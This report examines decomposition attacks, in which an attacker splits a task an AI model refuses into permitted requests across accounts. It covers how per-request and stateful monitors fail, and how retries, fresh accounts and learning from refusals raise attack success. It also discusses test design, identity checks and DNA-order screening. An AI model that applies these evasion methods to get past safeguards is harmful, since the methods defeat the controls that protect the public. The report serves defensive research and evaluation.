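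### How many harmless requests must the provider refuse?

Sun and colleagues imagine an ideal monitor to find the best result any provider could achieve. It remembers every request, has unlimited computing power, and knows which piece of which harmful task each request would supply, but it does not know who will combine the answers. No real monitor that works from the same records can do better.

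This monitor's difficulty comes from matched benign requests, in which ordinary users ask for the same pieces of help that the attacker needs. Suppose a task has three pieces, which 20, 8 and 12 ordinary users also request, and the attacker requests each piece once. The attack fails if any piece is missing, so the monitor can stop it with the fewest refusals by withholding the piece that eight ordinary users request. It cannot distinguish the attacker's request from theirs, so to be certain of stopping the attack, it must refuse all nine requests, eight of which are harmless.

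If the provider will accept only two false blocks on average, the monitor can refuse all nine requests a quarter of the time and answer them all otherwise. The attack then succeeds 75 per cent of the time. The paper's first theorem states that no policy can do better than

attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the expected number of harmless requests that the provider blocks, and D is the number it must block to stop every task. In the example, B is 2 and D is 8. With several tasks, D is calculated by taking the piece of each task that has the fewest matched requests and adding up those numbers. Attack success then means the success rate on the least protected task.

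The theorem assumes that the attacker attempts each piece once and that no two tasks share a piece. It also assumes that the attacker's request is equally likely to be any of the requests for that piece, so no visible feature distinguishes it from the others.

Sun and colleagues applied the formula to 91 tasks with 365 pieces. If each piece had one matched benign request, the provider would have to block one harmless request per task, or 91 of 365 (24.9 per cent). The dataset actually has 11,393 matched benign requests, with between 10 and 53 for each piece. Choosing the piece with the fewest matches in every task gives a D of 1,998, or 17.5 per cent of the harmless requests. A provider willing to block only 1 per cent of them, about 114, could not lower attack success below 94 per cent.

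A provider that aims to stop as many tasks as it can, rather than all of them, could stop a quarter while blocking 2.2 per cent of matched benign requests, if it started with the tasks that require blocking the fewest. Fewer benign requests also need to be blocked when tasks share pieces, because refusing one piece can disrupt several tasks. When the researchers altered the data so that tasks shared 80 per cent of their pieces, the proportion of matched benign requests blocked to stop every task fell from 17.5 to 13.4 per cent.

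Some tasks may be much easier to stop. If a task needs a piece that no ordinary user requests, the ideal monitor can refuse that piece without any false blocks. The theorem's pessimistic conclusion applies only to tasks whose pieces are all commonly requested.

### Recognising customers who return

The provider can also refuse fewer ordinary requests if ordinary users return under stable identities and the attacker always appears as a newcomer. It can then choose one necessary piece of each task, refuse the first request for that piece from an unfamiliar group, and answer requests for it from groups it already knows.

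In the most favourable arrangement that Sun and colleagues tested, all the ordinary requests for a given piece came from one established group. The rule then stopped every attack while wrongly blocking only one request per task, or 91 out of 11,393 (about 0.8 per cent). When each ordinary user's work arrived under a new identity instead, stopping every attack again meant wrongly blocking 17.5 per cent of ordinary requests.

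Real customers would fall between these extremes, since every established customer was once new. The researchers also assigned the ordinary requests to groups at random, in 800 arrangements. When the rule against newcomers blocked 1 per cent of matched benign requests, the median attack success rate was 80 per cent, and the rate was above 35 per cent in at least 95 per cent of the arrangements.

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* describes a similar drawback that Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick had found with pseudonyms that are easy to replace. If people can discard a bad reputation by taking a new name, a community has to distrust all newcomers, including honest ones.

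### Why retries remove the advantage

The 0.8 per cent figure holds only if nobody asks again after a refusal. If an attacker can make two attempts, the provider has to refuse both. Ordinary users also try again, and since the provider cannot tell them apart from the attacker, it has to refuse their second attempts too. The same protection therefore requires about twice as many false blocks, so a fixed allowance of false blocks provides about half as much protection.

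The paper's second theorem gives the exact relationship:

attack success = max(0, 1 − β / [d × (R − (R − 1)β)])

Here β is the share of harmless requests that the provider blocks, R is the number of attempts, and d is the share it would have to block to stop every task if each person made only one attempt. In the favourable case, d is about 0.8 per cent. The table shows what happens when β is 1 per cent.

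| Attempts at each piece | Lowest possible attack success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 8 | 84% |
| 16 | 92% |

Part of this decline comes from how the formula counts false blocks. If a provider refuses one customer 16 times, the formula counts 16 false blocks, although only one person went without help. Sun and colleagues also give a version that counts a piece of ordinary work as one false block, and only if every attempt at it fails. The number of attempts then makes no difference to attack success. Under that measure, a provider can preserve its protection by refusing consistently, but the affected customers never get an answer.

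An attacker who retries also learns from each decision whether a request got through, but the provider does not learn whether it refused an attacker or an honest customer. In simulations, a standard learning algorithm given only these decisions raised attack success to 99.4 per cent, compared with 47.2 per cent for an attacker that did not learn.

### Ten policies under two caps

Sun and colleagues then tested policies on actual text. They wrote 500 synthetic programming tasks related to computer security, set nine aside for development, and confirmed that two commercial models refused the other 491. A local model with its refusals removed attempted each task alone, then split it into separate requests. The researchers kept 262 tasks that the local model could complete only with the answers to those requests. In 91 of these tasks, every request had at least ten matched benign requests.

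Language models wrote the matched benign requests by putting each piece into a different, harmless setting. The researchers kept a request only if its answer was a working program that passed the same tests as the attacker's piece. They also collected 1.5 million unrelated requests, mostly from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

The researchers capped false blocks at 1 per cent of matched benign requests and 0.5 per cent of the unrelated ones. The ten policies included one with no defence and one with perfect knowledge of which piece each request supplied. The researchers set each ordinary policy's threshold on separate tasks, then tested it on 21 tasks similar to those used in development and 23 from unfamiliar families. The table gives results in per cent for one attempt at each piece, with false blocks above the 1 per cent cap in bold.

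| Policy | Attack success, similar tasks | Matched benign requests blocked | Attack success, unfamiliar tasks | Matched benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6 | **1.3** | 100 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian, a per-request filter | 100 | 0 | 99.0 | 0.3 |
| TwinGate | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Clustering monitor | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
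| Running summary with a judge | 97.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | **64.7** |
| Judge with descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.4 | **1.4** | 48.6 | **19.0** |
| Neutral records with a separate judge | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Tally of recognised pieces | 93.9 | **1.4** | 83.5 | **4.6** |
| Perfect recognition of pieces | 0 | **22.3** | 0 | **25.5** |

Every policy stayed within the cap for unrelated requests, but none that also met the 1 per cent cap reduced attack success below 97.6 per cent. Poorly placed thresholds explain only part of this. When the researchers chose new thresholds using the unfamiliar tasks, the lowest attack success rate was 96.3 per cent with 1 per cent of matched benign requests blocked, and 60.3 per cent with 10 per cent blocked. Stopping every attack required blocking 65.4 per cent of the matched benign requests.

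The policy with perfect recognition stopped every attack when it kept one record for all customers, but it also blocked more than a fifth of matched benign requests because it treated strangers as if they were sharing answers. When it kept a separate record for each linkable group, it blocked no benign requests, but every attack succeeded. The policy lacked information about who held which answers. A reference monitor with that information stopped every attack and blocked no benign requests.

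Some defences worked until the attacker tried again. In a separate check of whether the test could detect a successful defence, the tally of recognised pieces stopped every attack within the caps, and the word-pattern classifier held attack success to about 9 per cent. When attackers were allowed a second attempt, they succeeded about 99 per cent of the time against both.

### How far to trust the experiment

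The 100 per cent figures cover only tasks whose pieces had already been shown to fit together, which were 53 per cent of those the researchers screened, so they do not show that splitting a task always works. In the main results, an attack counts as successful once the attacker has received every piece. The tasks were also small programs that a computer could check, so the figures are weak evidence about fields such as biology.

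The test was unfair to several of the monitors. Every matched benign request began with the same 162 characters, followed by a long background passage. Four of the monitors read only the first 400 characters of a request, so they never reached the question in 2,488 of the 2,491 matched benign requests in the main test. All four also relied on the same small language model, because a larger one would have cost too much to run. TwinGate read less than 5 per cent of a typical request. Sun and colleagues found these faults themselves, and a repaired TwinGate still blocked nothing when held to both caps.

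The poor results of those monitors are therefore weak evidence about what better monitors could do. The policy with perfect recognition is stronger evidence, because it made no reading errors and still could not meet the cap.

A deeper limitation is that the experiment assumes attack requests look like harmless ones. The researchers took all the requests for a piece, chose one to be the attacker's, and repeated the test until each request had been the attacker's about equally often. This prevented a monitor from succeeding merely by recognising how the researchers had written the attack. It also means the experiment cannot show whether the two kinds of request are indistinguishable in practice. Public data are not enough to settle that question, because they do not show who combines answers after receiving them.

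The number of matched benign requests also matters. One version of the test on unfamiliar tasks included only as many of these as attack requests. The monitor with a running summary then held attack success to 40 per cent on the first attempt, but the rate rose to 84 per cent with five attempts. A provider may be better able to protect specialised pieces that few people need than common programming functions.

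The 1 per cent cap is also a choice. In one simulated mix of traffic, only about six harmless requests in 10,000 asked for any of the pieces. The policy with perfect recognition would block only about one in 6,500 of all harmless requests in that mix. Sun and colleagues warn that this figure makes the defence seem less disruptive than it is, because the policy would still refuse a quarter of the people who need those pieces.

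Which measure matters more depends on the harm. A provider that already accepts blocking some legitimate biology work to prevent a catastrophe might accept refusing a quarter of a small group. Refusing a quarter of programmers to prevent a minor fraud would be much harder to justify. The figure of a quarter also holds only if the provider has a complete list of harmful tasks and recognizes their pieces perfectly, which no provider does.

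### Are new identities free and untraceable?

The argument about retries also depends on new identities being easy to get. The theory assumes they are free, which is nearly true on many websites. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that, in the year to July 2025, vendors charged an average of $0.26 to verify a fake account by text message in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. The average was $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo ID rules.

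The tasks in the experiment had four pieces on average, so a separate US verification for each piece would cost about a dollar in total. That would not stop a serious attacker, although the cost adds up for someone who needs thousands of accounts. The Cambridge figures cover social media and commercial platforms, not AI services in particular. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large vendor and more than 90 per cent with another.

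A provider can also overestimate what its own checks cost an attacker. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, point out that one phone number can often verify several accounts. Using published prices, they calculated that assuming one number per account overstates the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They cite an earlier study of Google accounts, in which 58 per cent of abusive accounts used a phone number shared by five or more accounts.

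Bans are also weaker when users can easily create new identities. OpenAI tells developers that blocking a user's identifier works only if the user cannot simply open a new account.

However, it may still be possible to link new accounts to the same person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes how language models can link a person's pseudonymous accounts, even across different platforms or periods. If a provider could do this reliably, it could group the attacker's requests again, and an ordinary stateful monitor could add them up. But a few technical questions probably reveal much less about their author than an online profile does. Using the same methods on every customer would also seriously intrude on their privacy.

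Researchers who study fake reviews face the same limit. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) describes how to detect organised manipulation by looking for accounts that take part repeatedly. According to the paper, one-off attacks and disposable or unlinkable identities may leave nothing to detect.

### Why other monitors did better

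These results differ from those of Brown and colleagues, whose monitor succeeded by comparing requests from different accounts, mainly because of what the harmless users were doing. Few of the ordinary coding and web-browsing sessions in that test would have needed the same pieces of help as the attacks. The researchers also told their monitor to treat all exercises in breaking into systems as forbidden, so the test did not measure how often it would wrongly block students who practise on the same exercises.

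TwinGate's original test had a similar gap, because Sun and colleagues did not match the harmless requests to the particular pieces an attacker needed. They took the harmless requests from general collections of instructions and included ordinary tasks split with the same models as the harmful ones, which made the writing style comparable.

In the newer experiment, five of the eight scoring methods were very good at telling requests for the pieces from unrelated traffic, with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. After the researchers removed the text that all the matched benign requests shared, the AUC for telling the original attack requests from matched benign ones was 0.49 to 0.54, about the same as guessing. A monitor can therefore pick out the few customers who ask about a sensitive subject without being able to identify which of them is assembling a harmful whole.

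The monitor that compares accounts relies on traces shared by the requests. Brown and colleagues found that it flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. The theorem does not rule out such successes, because it covers only attacks whose requests leave no more evidence of a common purpose than strangers' requests would.

Many real campaigns leave evidence that links their accounts, often outside the text, such as the payment methods that DeepSeek's accounts shared. But providers can report only the campaigns they detect, so their reports cannot show how many others left no such evidence.

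## How should a test measure harm that appears only in the sum?

In a controlled test, researchers know which requests belong to the attack, so they can measure how often providers miss attacks, which reports of real campaigns cannot show. But most safety tests examine one answer at a time, so their scores do not reflect harm that comes from combining answers.

### Why the usual test misses it

In the usual test, researchers send a model a list of harmful requests, with or without a jailbreak, and count the forbidden answers. A decomposition attack with six pieces produces six permitted answers, so the count is zero. Six questions about gardening would get the same count, even though the attacker may be able to combine the six answers from the attack into something harmful.

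Splitting the requests in an existing test rarely helps, because few of the tasks are both hard for weak models and refused by strong ones. Brown and colleagues found that HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, is too easy. With a simple jailbreak, most of the models they tried scored above 80 per cent on its chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks. If a weak model can do a task, an attacker has no reason to split it and involve a strong one. Tests of dangerous knowledge, such as WMDP, tend instead to contain questions that strong models rarely refuse. Brown and colleagues also tried standard jailbreak tasks and difficult mathematics, and found no questions that met both conditions.

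Glukhov and colleagues proposed a leakage measure that adds up what a user learns from several answers, but it does not show whether the user can turn that knowledge into a working product.

### Choosing the tasks

The model under test must refuse the whole task. If it would do the task on request, nobody needs to split it, and a successful attack does not test the filter. A refusal by a different model is not enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, correctly answered most of the biology questions that Brown and colleagues had kept because a Claude model refused them.

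The model must also allow each part on its own, or the test will measure how well the filter detects parts that are individually harmful. For DecompBench, the set of agent tasks in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, three filters rated the parts. People checked 150 of each filter's ratings and agreed with 95 to 99 per cent of them. Sun and colleagues sent each part on its own to the protected service itself, which is stronger evidence because a provider's safeguards may differ from a filter that anyone can download.

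A test can measure misuse uplift only on tasks that the weak model fails without the strong model's help. Working alone, the weak model should get the same chances as the attacker, including the chance to split the task and answer every part itself. In the tweet experiment by Jones and colleagues, most of the improvement came from splitting. A comparison with the weak model's unsplit attempts would have wrongly attributed that improvement to the strong model.

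The tasks must also be achievable, because a test full of impossible tasks would make any safeguard look perfect. Researchers can rule this out by solving the tasks themselves or giving them to a strong model that does not refuse.

Finally, an attack should count as successful only if the finished product works. Partial credit can mislead. In DecompBench, the weak Llama model completed none of the whole tasks but passed 5.9 per cent of the individual checks. Counting the pieces an attacker receives is also imperfect, because they may not fit together. Sun and colleagues counted pieces only for tasks whose pieces they had already shown to fit together, so a defence got no credit for the attacker's assembly errors.

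Perhaps few candidate tasks meet all these conditions. Brown and colleagues kept only about 1 per cent of their biology questions. Researchers should publish the share of tasks they kept, because success rates on those tasks do not apply to harmful tasks in general.

### Testing a defence

A defence that refuses everything stops every attack, so a test of a defence also needs harmless users. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) gives the example of a question about viral surface proteins, where the right response depends on who is asking and why. The test therefore needs benign requests matched to the attacker's, because requests for recipes would not show whether a defence can tell a student from an attacker.

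If the defence looks for accounts that act together, the test's harmless traffic must include innocent coordination. Students in one class may send nearly identical questions the night before a deadline, and colleagues may spend a week on the same project. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) describes a monitor that looks each week for a group of accounts whose queries are jointly unusual compared with those of real groups of users from past weeks. Shuffling queries among accounts to create the comparison would be easier, but it would break up the classes and project teams that the monitor must not flag.

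Researchers should set a limit on false blocks before the test, with separate figures for matched and unrelated requests. They should also choose the defence's alarm threshold on separate data from the data they score. When Pramod and colleagues did this, the scores for well-timed alarms fell by about 12 percentage points on average for monitors based on one model.

Researchers also need to state the unit over which the defence adds up requests, such as a conversation, an account or all traffic. A good result for single accounts is weak evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who has ten. Sun and colleagues recommend that researchers explain why requests in the same unit are likely to belong together, and report what happens when attackers open new accounts, retry or learn from refusals.

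The test has to continue after the first refusal, because a real attacker might get the same piece by rewording the request or using another account. Brown and colleagues counted distributed agent attacks as caught after one refusal, which can make a defence look more effective than it is.

Time to detection matters because an alarm may come too late to prevent the harm. But an average can hide missed attacks if it counts them as detected at the last step. For example, if ten attacks take 40 steps each, a monitor that catches five after 10 steps and misses the rest, which count as 40 steps each, averages 25 steps. A monitor that catches all ten after 25 steps has the same average. Researchers should therefore report the share of attacks caught as well as the time to detection.

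Very early alarms can also inflate a score. DecomposedHarm, the older set of tasks for monitors, gives credit for any alarm from the first message up to the request that makes the harmful goal achievable. Pramod and colleagues give credit only for alarms within a narrower period, which had a median length of 10 messages in their split tasks.

### An invented scorecard

A hypothetical test has 100 harmful tasks, each made up of four pieces, and 100,000 harmless requests, 1,000 of which match a piece that an attacker needs.

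| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmful tasks completed without the defence | 80 of 100 |
| Harmful tasks completed with the defence | 7 of 100 |
| All harmless requests blocked | 549 of 100,000 (0.55%) |
| Unrelated harmless requests blocked | 99 of 99,000 (0.1%) |
| Matched benign requests blocked | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |
| Attackers' requests blocked | 180 of 400 (45%) |

The provider could truthfully use the first three rows to claim that its defence stops nine in ten attacks that would otherwise succeed and blocks only about one in 180 harmless requests. But the last two rows show that the defence cannot tell an attacker from anyone else who needs the same help. It refuses 45 per cent of the requests it recognises as sensitive, as if at random.

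This defence stops most attacks only because an attacker needs all four pieces. The chance that all four requests get through is 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 9 per cent, so attackers complete about 7 tasks instead of 80. If the defence makes a new random decision on each attempt, attackers complete about 32 tasks with two tries per piece and about 74 with five. If the provider instead limited false blocks to 1 per cent of matched benign requests, attackers facing the same coin-tossing method would complete about 77 tasks on the first attempt.

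To expose this problem, Sun and colleagues divide the share of attack requests that a defence blocks by the share of matched benign requests it blocks. The invented defence has a ratio of 1, so it does not distinguish attacks from benign requests. In their experiment, the monitor that kept a running summary stopped nearly every attack on unfamiliar tasks, but its ratio was only 1.23. Most of its apparent success came from blocking requests indiscriminately, including those of ordinary users.

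### How the existing tests compare

The table compares five tests. Brown and colleagues built two of them: the biology questions in Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses and the later test of distributed agent attacks.

| Requirement | Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses | DecompBench | Distributed agent attacks | Pramod and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task refused | By the model used for selection | By most agents | Not required | Not required | Yes, by two models |
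| Each part allowed | No, many refused | About 97% | Not required | Checked by people | Yes |
| Weak model alone fails | Yes | Yes, on whole tasks | Yes, on ten exercises | Not required | Yes, on whole tasks |
| Task achievable | Three models agree on the answer | Checked by hand | Known solutions | Simulated only | Working solutions |
| What counts as success | Correct multiple-choice answer | Changes to a simulated workplace | Hidden text found | Not scored | All pieces received |
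| Harmless comparison | Same subjects | No defence tested | Ordinary coding and browsing | Similar harmless tasks | Matched benign requests |
| Limit on false blocks | None fixed | No defence tested | None fixed | 10% of conversations | 1% of matched, 0.5% of unrelated requests |
| Unit | Account | No defence tested | All traffic | Conversation | Several, including all traffic |
| Fresh accounts and retries | No | No defence tested | Fresh accounts; retries in a separate exercise | No | Both |
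| Time to detection | No | No defence tested | Yes | Yes | Only whether the block came before completion |

No test meets every requirement. Sun and colleagues' test comes closest, but its tasks are small synthetic programs. DecompBench has more varied tasks and checks what the agent actually changed, so adding matched benign requests and a defence to it would be a useful next step.

Some of the gaps matter more than others. Pramod and colleagues set out to measure when a monitor raises the alarm, which doesn't require showing that a weak model would fail. Without that evidence, though, their results cannot show how much a strong model adds to an attack.

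### Images, audio and video

Some image tests meet part of the standard. Lee and colleagues judge the finished image in their four-step test, but many of their tasks would probably fail the weak-model requirement. Qwen-Image, an open model, produced harmful images on direct request more than twice as often as GPT-5 did in four steps, so an attacker who would accept any harmful image would have had little need for GPT-5. Jones and colleagues included a weak model working alone in their image experiment but did not test a defence.

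*Hidden in Plain Sight* lists tests for other media as future work. *Multi2AV-Safety* covers video with sound, but it combines several inputs in one request rather than joining several outputs into a longer work. To test composition in video, evaluators would have to join the clips and judge the result in order, because a sequence can be harmful even when no single frame is. For speech, they would have to judge the edited recording, preferably by asking listeners whether they noticed the joins.

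### What companies and official evaluators report

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) shows how a company can report detailed misuse results without covering split tasks. Its table of malicious-use tests gives a violation rate of zero for plain harmful chat requests, at most 2 per cent for those with a jailbreak, and 30 per cent for harmful agent tasks. It also covers prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an agent. The table reports nothing on tasks split between conversations or accounts.

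A risk report from Anthropic lists protections meant to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons: real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls and rewards for outsiders who find flaws. Offline monitoring and access controls are particularly relevant to split tasks. To judge them, outsiders would need to know what share of realistic test campaigns these two protections stop and how many legitimate researchers they obstruct.

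Official guidance allows for such tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence, reassess regularly and decide whether the evidence is sufficient. One example requirement is that safeguards prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. Safeguards would fail that requirement if a decomposition attack succeeded, even if every answer complied with the rules. But the institute's summary of the guidance does not mention split tasks or coordinated accounts, so a developer could follow the five steps without testing either.

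A follow-up the institute published in May 2025 offers a way to include them. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe a developer who asks testers to get past the safeguards, estimates the effort required, and uses that estimate in a model of how much the AI would add to the risk. For a decomposition attack, the effort would include planning the questions, opening accounts, checking the answers and combining them.

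The institute's published results include the time its testers need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a model's safety rules. According to Computer Weekly, that time rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. A decomposition attack may not need a jailbreak, so a provider could improve greatly on this measure without getting better at stopping split tasks.

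*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, finds that current evaluations largely focus on safeguards in the model and do not cover access controls or monitoring after release. It recommends that companies report false alarms on harmless requests and publish separate results for each major way of offering a model. Separate results matter for split tasks because an attacker can send each piece to whichever version has the weakest safeguards.

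Results for a live service also go out of date. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its refusal test change from one day to the next, and treats this as evidence that companies keep modifying their safeguards. Anyone testing split tasks should therefore record the date of each run and repeat the direct request each time, in case the model no longer refuses it.

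### From benchmark scores to real people

In most of these tests, models split the tasks and combined the answers. People may do worse than models because they misunderstand an answer or lack practical skill, or better because they notice mistakes and change the plan.

Studies of biology show how much the choice of task matters. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure with access to AI as with only the internet. Writing a plan is closer to a real project than answering a multiple-choice question, but a real project also requires carrying out the plan.

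Active Site, a research organisation, tested that step in a randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2 per cent of participants with access to language models completed the full laboratory workflow, against 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. With groups of about equal size, those percentages represent roughly four people and five, so the difference means very little.

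The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In a combined estimate, they were about 1.4 times as likely as the internet group to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with either no benefit or a large one. It also used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those available in late 2026.

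The gap between advice and success is probably smaller for software, where an agent can also do the practical work. In biology, a high score on a test of split questions is much weaker evidence that a person could finish the project.

A human trial of decomposition would need one group with a search engine, one with a search engine and a weak model, and one with both that could also send permitted questions to a strong model. The difference in performance between the groups with and without the strong model would be the human equivalent of misuse uplift. Researchers could replace dangerous projects with harmless ones that have a similar number of steps and similar difficulty.

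## Which restrictions still work when outputs are combined?

Sun and colleagues proved that a provider cannot always tell from requests alone whether they come from one attacker with several accounts or from several unrelated users. Some restrictions avoid this problem because they rely on something other than the requests, such as proof of who is asking. Others limit what a tool is able to do, or check the finished product when someone tries to use it.

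### Establishing who is asking

OpenAI lets developers attach a safety identifier to each user's requests. This is a code that stays the same across requests, and the developer makes it by hashing the user's username or email address, which scrambles the text in a way that is hard to reverse. If one user spreads ten questions over ten conversations, OpenAI can use the code to connect the questions, even if the app has thousands of other users.

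The identifiers are optional, and a visitor who hasn't logged in may get a new one each session. Someone who opens a second account with another email address gets a second identifier. OpenAI advises developers to make users log in, and says that requiring a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further.

Trusted-access programmes check identity more thoroughly and give verified users more help. OpenAI's programme for security work began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The company later added more levels and now calls the programme Daybreak.

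| Level | Who can get it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Standard safeguards apply |
| Daybreak Blue | Verified individuals and organisations doing defensive work | Some general models refuse less |
| Daybreak Red | Separately approved organisations | More models refuse less, and specialised security models become available |

OpenAI says individual applicants must be adults with a paid plan and a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that applicants go through a government ID check. The key holds a login credential that nobody can copy, so a reseller cannot give hundreds of strangers access by sharing a password. The reseller could still forward the strangers' requests, though OpenAI forbids this.

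The rules for biology focus on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The institution must also have controls against misuse by its own staff and report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

Verifying users can reduce false blocks. In the earlier example, the provider had to refuse nine requests, eight of them from ordinary users, to be sure of stopping one attack. If seven of those eight users had verified access, the provider could answer them and refuse only the other two requests, reducing false blocks from eight to one.

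Requiring special access for one piece of a harmful task works only if the provider refuses that piece to everyone else. The standard service answers most pieces of a decomposition attack, in which an attacker splits a harmful task into separate requests, so the attacker doesn't need to apply for special access. To stop these attacks this way, a provider would have to make its standard service considerably stricter.

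Some attackers will also pass the checks. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The 2025 espionage group told Claude it worked for security firms. An identity check would have forced the group to support that claim with documents or take over a real firm's account, which a state-sponsored group could probably have done.

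### Making new accounts expensive

Providers can also require payment or a waiting period for each new identity. Suppose each account needs a $20 subscription and a $30 security key. An honest customer would pay $50 once. Splitting a task across four accounts would cost $200, while a large distillation campaign with a thousand accounts would cost $50,000. Such a requirement discourages bulk misuse much more than a small decomposition attack.

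A waiting period for new accounts doesn't get longer when an attacker needs more of them, because the attacker can open them all at once. If new accounts had to wait 30 days before they could ask about sensitive subjects, someone who opened four on the same day would still wait only 30 days. The delay matters more after a ban. Distillers replaced their banned accounts within hours. With a waiting period, each replacement would have taken a month, unless they kept spare accounts ready.

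A refundable deposit would penalise repeat offenders more precisely. A customer might pay $500 and get it back after a year without violations, so an honest user would lose only the use of the money. But many students could not afford the deposit, and attackers who pay with stolen cards pass the cost to somebody else.

### Narrower tools and permissions

OpenAI's guide for developers recommends narrowing what an app can accept or return. One of its examples is a support service that selects the best existing help article instead of writing a new answer. A user who collected every answer from such a service would have only a copy of the company's help articles. The company can check in advance whether the whole collection is safe, which it can't do for a model that writes new text. However, the service can't answer questions that the articles don't cover.

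Agents need limits on their actions. For example, a company can let an agent read sales figures but not alter the audit log, and the database enforces that rule whatever instructions the agent receives. If someone split the task of falsifying the log into six innocent-looking steps and sent each in a fresh conversation, the attempt would still fail, because at least one step has to change the log.

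Permissions can also combine to cause harm. If one agent may read personnel files and another may send email, they can leak the files through a shared folder. The owner therefore has to consider what all the connected agents can do together.

In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash described a computer security policy for a similar problem, where consultants advise competing companies. A consultant may start with any company's files, but opening them removes access to the files of that company's direct competitors. A version for agents could block outgoing email from any agent that has received personnel data. This would also block useful work, such as emailing payslips, so someone would have to approve exceptions, and that person may stop reading the requests carefully if there are dozens a day.

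Permissions protect a system's owner from a disloyal employee or a hijacked agent, but they don't stop an attacker who runs an agent on their own computer and grants every permission it requests. The group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software was working on its own project, so no outside owner could restrict it.

### Withholding an ability

If a model cannot supply a piece of knowledge, no series of questions will extract it. But removing knowledge completely is difficult, and Glukhov and colleagues found that decomposition still worked after unlearning. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may be more thorough. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that more than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data used to train AI. However, a model may work out some of the missing material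 from general science, and much of the excluded data could also help researchers develop medicines.

A provider can instead withhold a capable model from the public. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, its most capable model for life sciences research, only to selected institutions. OpenAI's *Request access* says that an institution must name a person responsible for safety and give access only to staff with an approved need. Outsiders cannot collect even harmless-looking pieces from the model, though they can still ask other models for them.

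Commercial pressure tends to widen access. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a programme that lets approved partners use its restricted security models in products and services for their own customers. OpenAI then depends partly on those partners to know who is making a request.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some harmful projects need a physical product or service that another company can refuse to supply. *AI safety is not a model property* argues that defences against misuse should be placed mainly where attackers use a model's output, as email scanners are for phishing. The best-developed example in biology is screening orders for synthetic DNA.

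*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says that screening DNA orders looked more promising than any of the more than 200 other points for blocking a biological attack that its writers and their partners assessed. Nearly every way of engineering a dangerous pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and each order shows who the customer is and what they want. Screening also works regardless of which AI model, if any, helped the customer.

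On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a new screening policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, sets out its main rules:

- Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
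- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA.
- They must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised.

Violations can cost researchers their funding and make them ineligible for more for up to five years.

DNA screening has the same weakness as a per-request filter, because a customer can split an order. The minimum length for screening resembles a size cap. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the previous framework screened for dangerous sequences in stretches of 200 nucleotides. The threshold is now 50, so anyone trying to stay below it needs at least four times as many pieces. DNA is also much harder to join than text, because joining it takes laboratory work that can fail.

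Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, welcomed the policy but warned that even with the lower threshold, an attacker could divide an order among several suppliers, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report on coverage in the journal *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

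Tests had already exposed weaknesses in voluntary screening. In *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt wrote that his laboratory found it "surprisingly easy" to obtain fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, even from companies that check orders. According to IFP, experts fiercely debated the methods of a 2025 study that found widespread failures, but several unpublished studies support its general conclusion.

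### Does one careless supplier undo the rest?

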